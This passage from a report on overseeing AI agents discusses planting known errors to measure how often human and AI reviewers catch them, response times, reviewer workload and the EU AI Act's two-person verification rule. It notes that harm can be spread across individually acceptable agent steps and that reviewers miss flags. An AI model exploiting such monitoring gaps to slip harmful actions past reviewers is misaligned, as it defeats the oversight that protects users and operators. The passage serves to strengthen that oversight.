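Testers can directly measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting some. They add changes already known to be harmful and count how often reviewers reject them.

Other industries already test their staff by mixing cases with known answers into real work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening in the United States, projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images. American clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside those of real patients, without being told the correct results, or face sanctions. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent runs to test two AI reviewers, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, say that nobody has published a comparable test of human reviewers of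 AI agents.

Planting an error directly in the reviewer's queue tests only the reviewer. Planting it in the agent's transcript tests the whole chain, since the error must first get past the monitor, the filter and the summary. A company needs both tests, because a poor result for the whole chain doesn't show which step failed.

A useful estimate of the catch rate also takes time. Suppose a team handles 50 cases a week, two of them planted. If it catches 18 of the 20 planted cases over ten weeks, its catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. That is too wide to tell whether the true rate is good or mediocre.

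Planted errors can also measure dependence between reviewers, which is otherwise mostly guesswork. Suppose one reviewer misses 20 of 100 planted errors, and a second, checking the same 100 separately, misses ten. If their misses were unrelated, about two of those ten would be among the first reviewer's 20. If all ten are, the second check adds far less than the company thinks. The same test works when the second checker is an AI model, and would show whether buying a model from another developer had helped.

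The precedents fit agent review imperfectly. An X-ray screener looks for a weapon in one image, whereas the harm in an agent's run may come from four individually acceptable steps spread over two shifts. A laboratory sample has an agreed answer, but two competent managers might disagree about whether an agent's deletion was a mistake. Pistillo and colleagues also note that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so test results probably overstate how much reviewers catch on an ordinary day.

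The tests carry some risk. If a reviewer approves a planted deletion, the software must prevent it from running. Reviewers may also start to dismiss real problems as tests, the opposite of what the officer did in Hawaii. They should therefore treat every case as real and learn only afterwards which ones were planted.

### From a flag to a remedy

An agent can keep working after a reviewer has recognised a problem. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how long each stage of their response takes, up to the remedy. They infer from OpenAI's published documents that its staff should dismiss a flag quickly or pause the activity within 30 minutes. If OpenAI had reported only the time to review, its handling of the September incident would have looked excellent.

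The measure needs a strict definition of "remedy". Closing the case shouldn't count as a remedy if the agent is still running, and a remedy should also include telling the finance manager what happened to his invoices. An average can hide the worst cases, so a company should also report its longest delays.

Review speed alone can be misleading. A problem that the monitor never flags has no review time, and a team can improve its figures by dismissing flags without reading them. A planted error guards against both, because the tester knows when it began and whether it was real. She can also let the exercise run until someone has actually stopped the agent. A drill that ends when the reviewer presses "stop" won't show whether the stop failed. Hawaii's missile drills similarly ended before the steps that later caused trouble.

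### How much can one reviewer handle?

All of these practices take reviewers' time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists human oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a possible failure. Luo and Leon-Garcia similarly warn that reviews get worse when requests are frequent or rushed.

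Their prototype requested an average of 9.3 human decisions per run in its supply-chain example. A company that ran 30 such jobs a day would need about 280 decisions. In the second Magentic-UI study, people took at least 6.5 minutes on average to judge an agent's answer. At that speed, 280 decisions would take about 30 hours, or nearly four people's working days without breaks. One person making them all in eight hours would have about 100 seconds for each. Many single approvals take less time than judging a finished answer, so this estimate overstates the staff required, but 100 seconds is still far less than 6.5 minutes.

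At this volume, a second review also has to be the exception. Requiring one for every tenth decision adds 28 reviews a day, but requiring one for every decision adds 280, and both reviewers may end up skimming.

No study of agent reviewers establishes a safe number of reviews per hour. A company could estimate its own limit by planting errors and comparing how many reviewers catch on quiet and busy days. It would then need to make agents wait when the queue reaches that limit, or reviewers will have to speed up. AWS recommends monitoring queue length, passing a request to another reviewer if the first doesn't answer, and normally blocking the action if nobody does. But an agent that pauses after moving half of the customer records may leave the database in a worse state than if it had finished or never started, so someone should decide in advance where it can safely pause.

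### The EU's two-person requirement

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, will require a second human check only when an AI system identifies a person from biometric data such as a face. The organisation using the system may not act on the identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

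The rule covers only the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, a list of high-risk uses. That point, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A face scan that lets an employee into her own account would therefore fall outside the rule. Software that searches a media archive for selected people, such as public figures, falls within it, according to the European Commission's *Biometrics* page. The rule does not cover an agent that deletes customer accounts, even if the deletion cannot be undone.

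There is also an exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but it applies only where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Two people can satisfy the rule without being very independent. The Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be operating the system. Article 14(5) requires separate verification but doesn't specify what evidence each person must use. If both compare the same blurred photograph with the system's suggested match, they may well make the same mistake.

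The requirement does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), came into force on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which the rules for Annex III systems apply.
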